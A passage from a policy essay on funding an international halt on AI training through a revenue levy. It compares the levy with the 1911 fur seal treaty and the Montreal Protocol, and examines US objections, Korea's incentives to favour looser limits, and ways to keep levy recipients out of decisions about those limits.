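OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so Washington would see a levy on them as a foreign tax on American success. The United States has opposed similar taxes before. When France introduced a 3 percent tax on large digital companies in 2019, Washington threatened tariffs. Canada dropped its own digital tax in 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

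The fur seal treaty had the same imbalance. About four-fifths of the seals bred on American islands, so the United States supplied most of the skins that others received. It accepted this because it also gained most from the ban on hunting at sea. American leaders could defend a levy on the same grounds if they came to believe that a halt protected their country from disaster. They would have to believe it firmly enough to tax companies that employ many Americans and were planning to raise money from the public.

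Charging the tax where customers live would weaken the objection. If 40 percent of the two developers' revenue came from outside the United States, foreign customers would account for $5 billion of a $12.5 billion tax. But some of those customers would be Korean and Dutch, and would help pay for their own countries' compensation. Basing the tax on chips instead of revenue would raise more from China, whose developers often release models as free downloads and so earn less from each one.

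The governments that collect the levy might still not hand over the money. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that the main effect of the Montreal Protocol's payments was to change what rich countries had to cooperate on, because they now had to agree to pay for poorer countries' emissions cuts as well as make their own. A levy would likewise require governments to cooperate on payments as well as on the halt. Washington might enforce the ban on training faithfully and still keep the proceeds in a bad budget year. The coalition could reduce this risk by having companies pay directly into an international account, much as the owners of the sealing islands delivered skins to foreign agents on the spot at the end of each season.

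### Pressure to permit more AI

A state that receives a share of AI revenue earns more when the coalition permits more AI. Suppose a looser rule adds $50 billion a year to developers' revenue. A 10 percent levy on that revenue would raise $5 billion, and Korea's two-thirds share would be about $3.3 billion. Even without the levy, Korea would sell more memory. If developers spend 15 cents of each extra dollar on computing, and a third of that reaches Korean companies, those companies would gain $2.5 billion in sales. The levy would more than double Korea's financial interest in the looser rule.

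The sealing countries faced this conflict between protection and income. The 1911 treaty let Russia and Japan stop killing seals during its first five years. In the last ten, it required each of them to kill at least 5 percent of its herd every year, so that the others would have something to share, unless the herd fell below 18,000 seals in Russia's case or 6,500 in Japan's. An AI treaty with a similar minimum would oblige members to keep earning revenue from AI systems that inspectors had begun to worry about.

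Sharing revenue also carries a risk, because a government that earns a percentage of each sale has one more reason to approve it. In Washington's dealings with Nvidia, the government's share rose from 15 to 25 percent as it moved from licensing a weakened chip to licensing a much better one. The money may not have decided the matter, since officials gave other reasons for the change, including the wish to keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology.

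Capping each supplier's payment at its verified loss would not remove the incentive to favor looser rules. Korea would receive 9 cents for each dollar lost, far below the cap, so its payment would still rise with every extra dollar of AI revenue. A fixed dollar payment would work better because looser rules would not increase Korea's income from the levy. But suppliers would then give up the growing income that makes a revenue share attractive.

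The coalition could instead keep states that receive levy money out of decisions about the limit. Under Miotti's draft, all members would meet at least once a year to review the limit, so states that relied partly on the levy for income would help set it. A separate technical body could decide what is safe, with no power over the money and no funding from it. American officials would need to stay out of that decision as much as Korean ones, because a 10 percent levy would leave American companies with the other 90 percent of the revenue.
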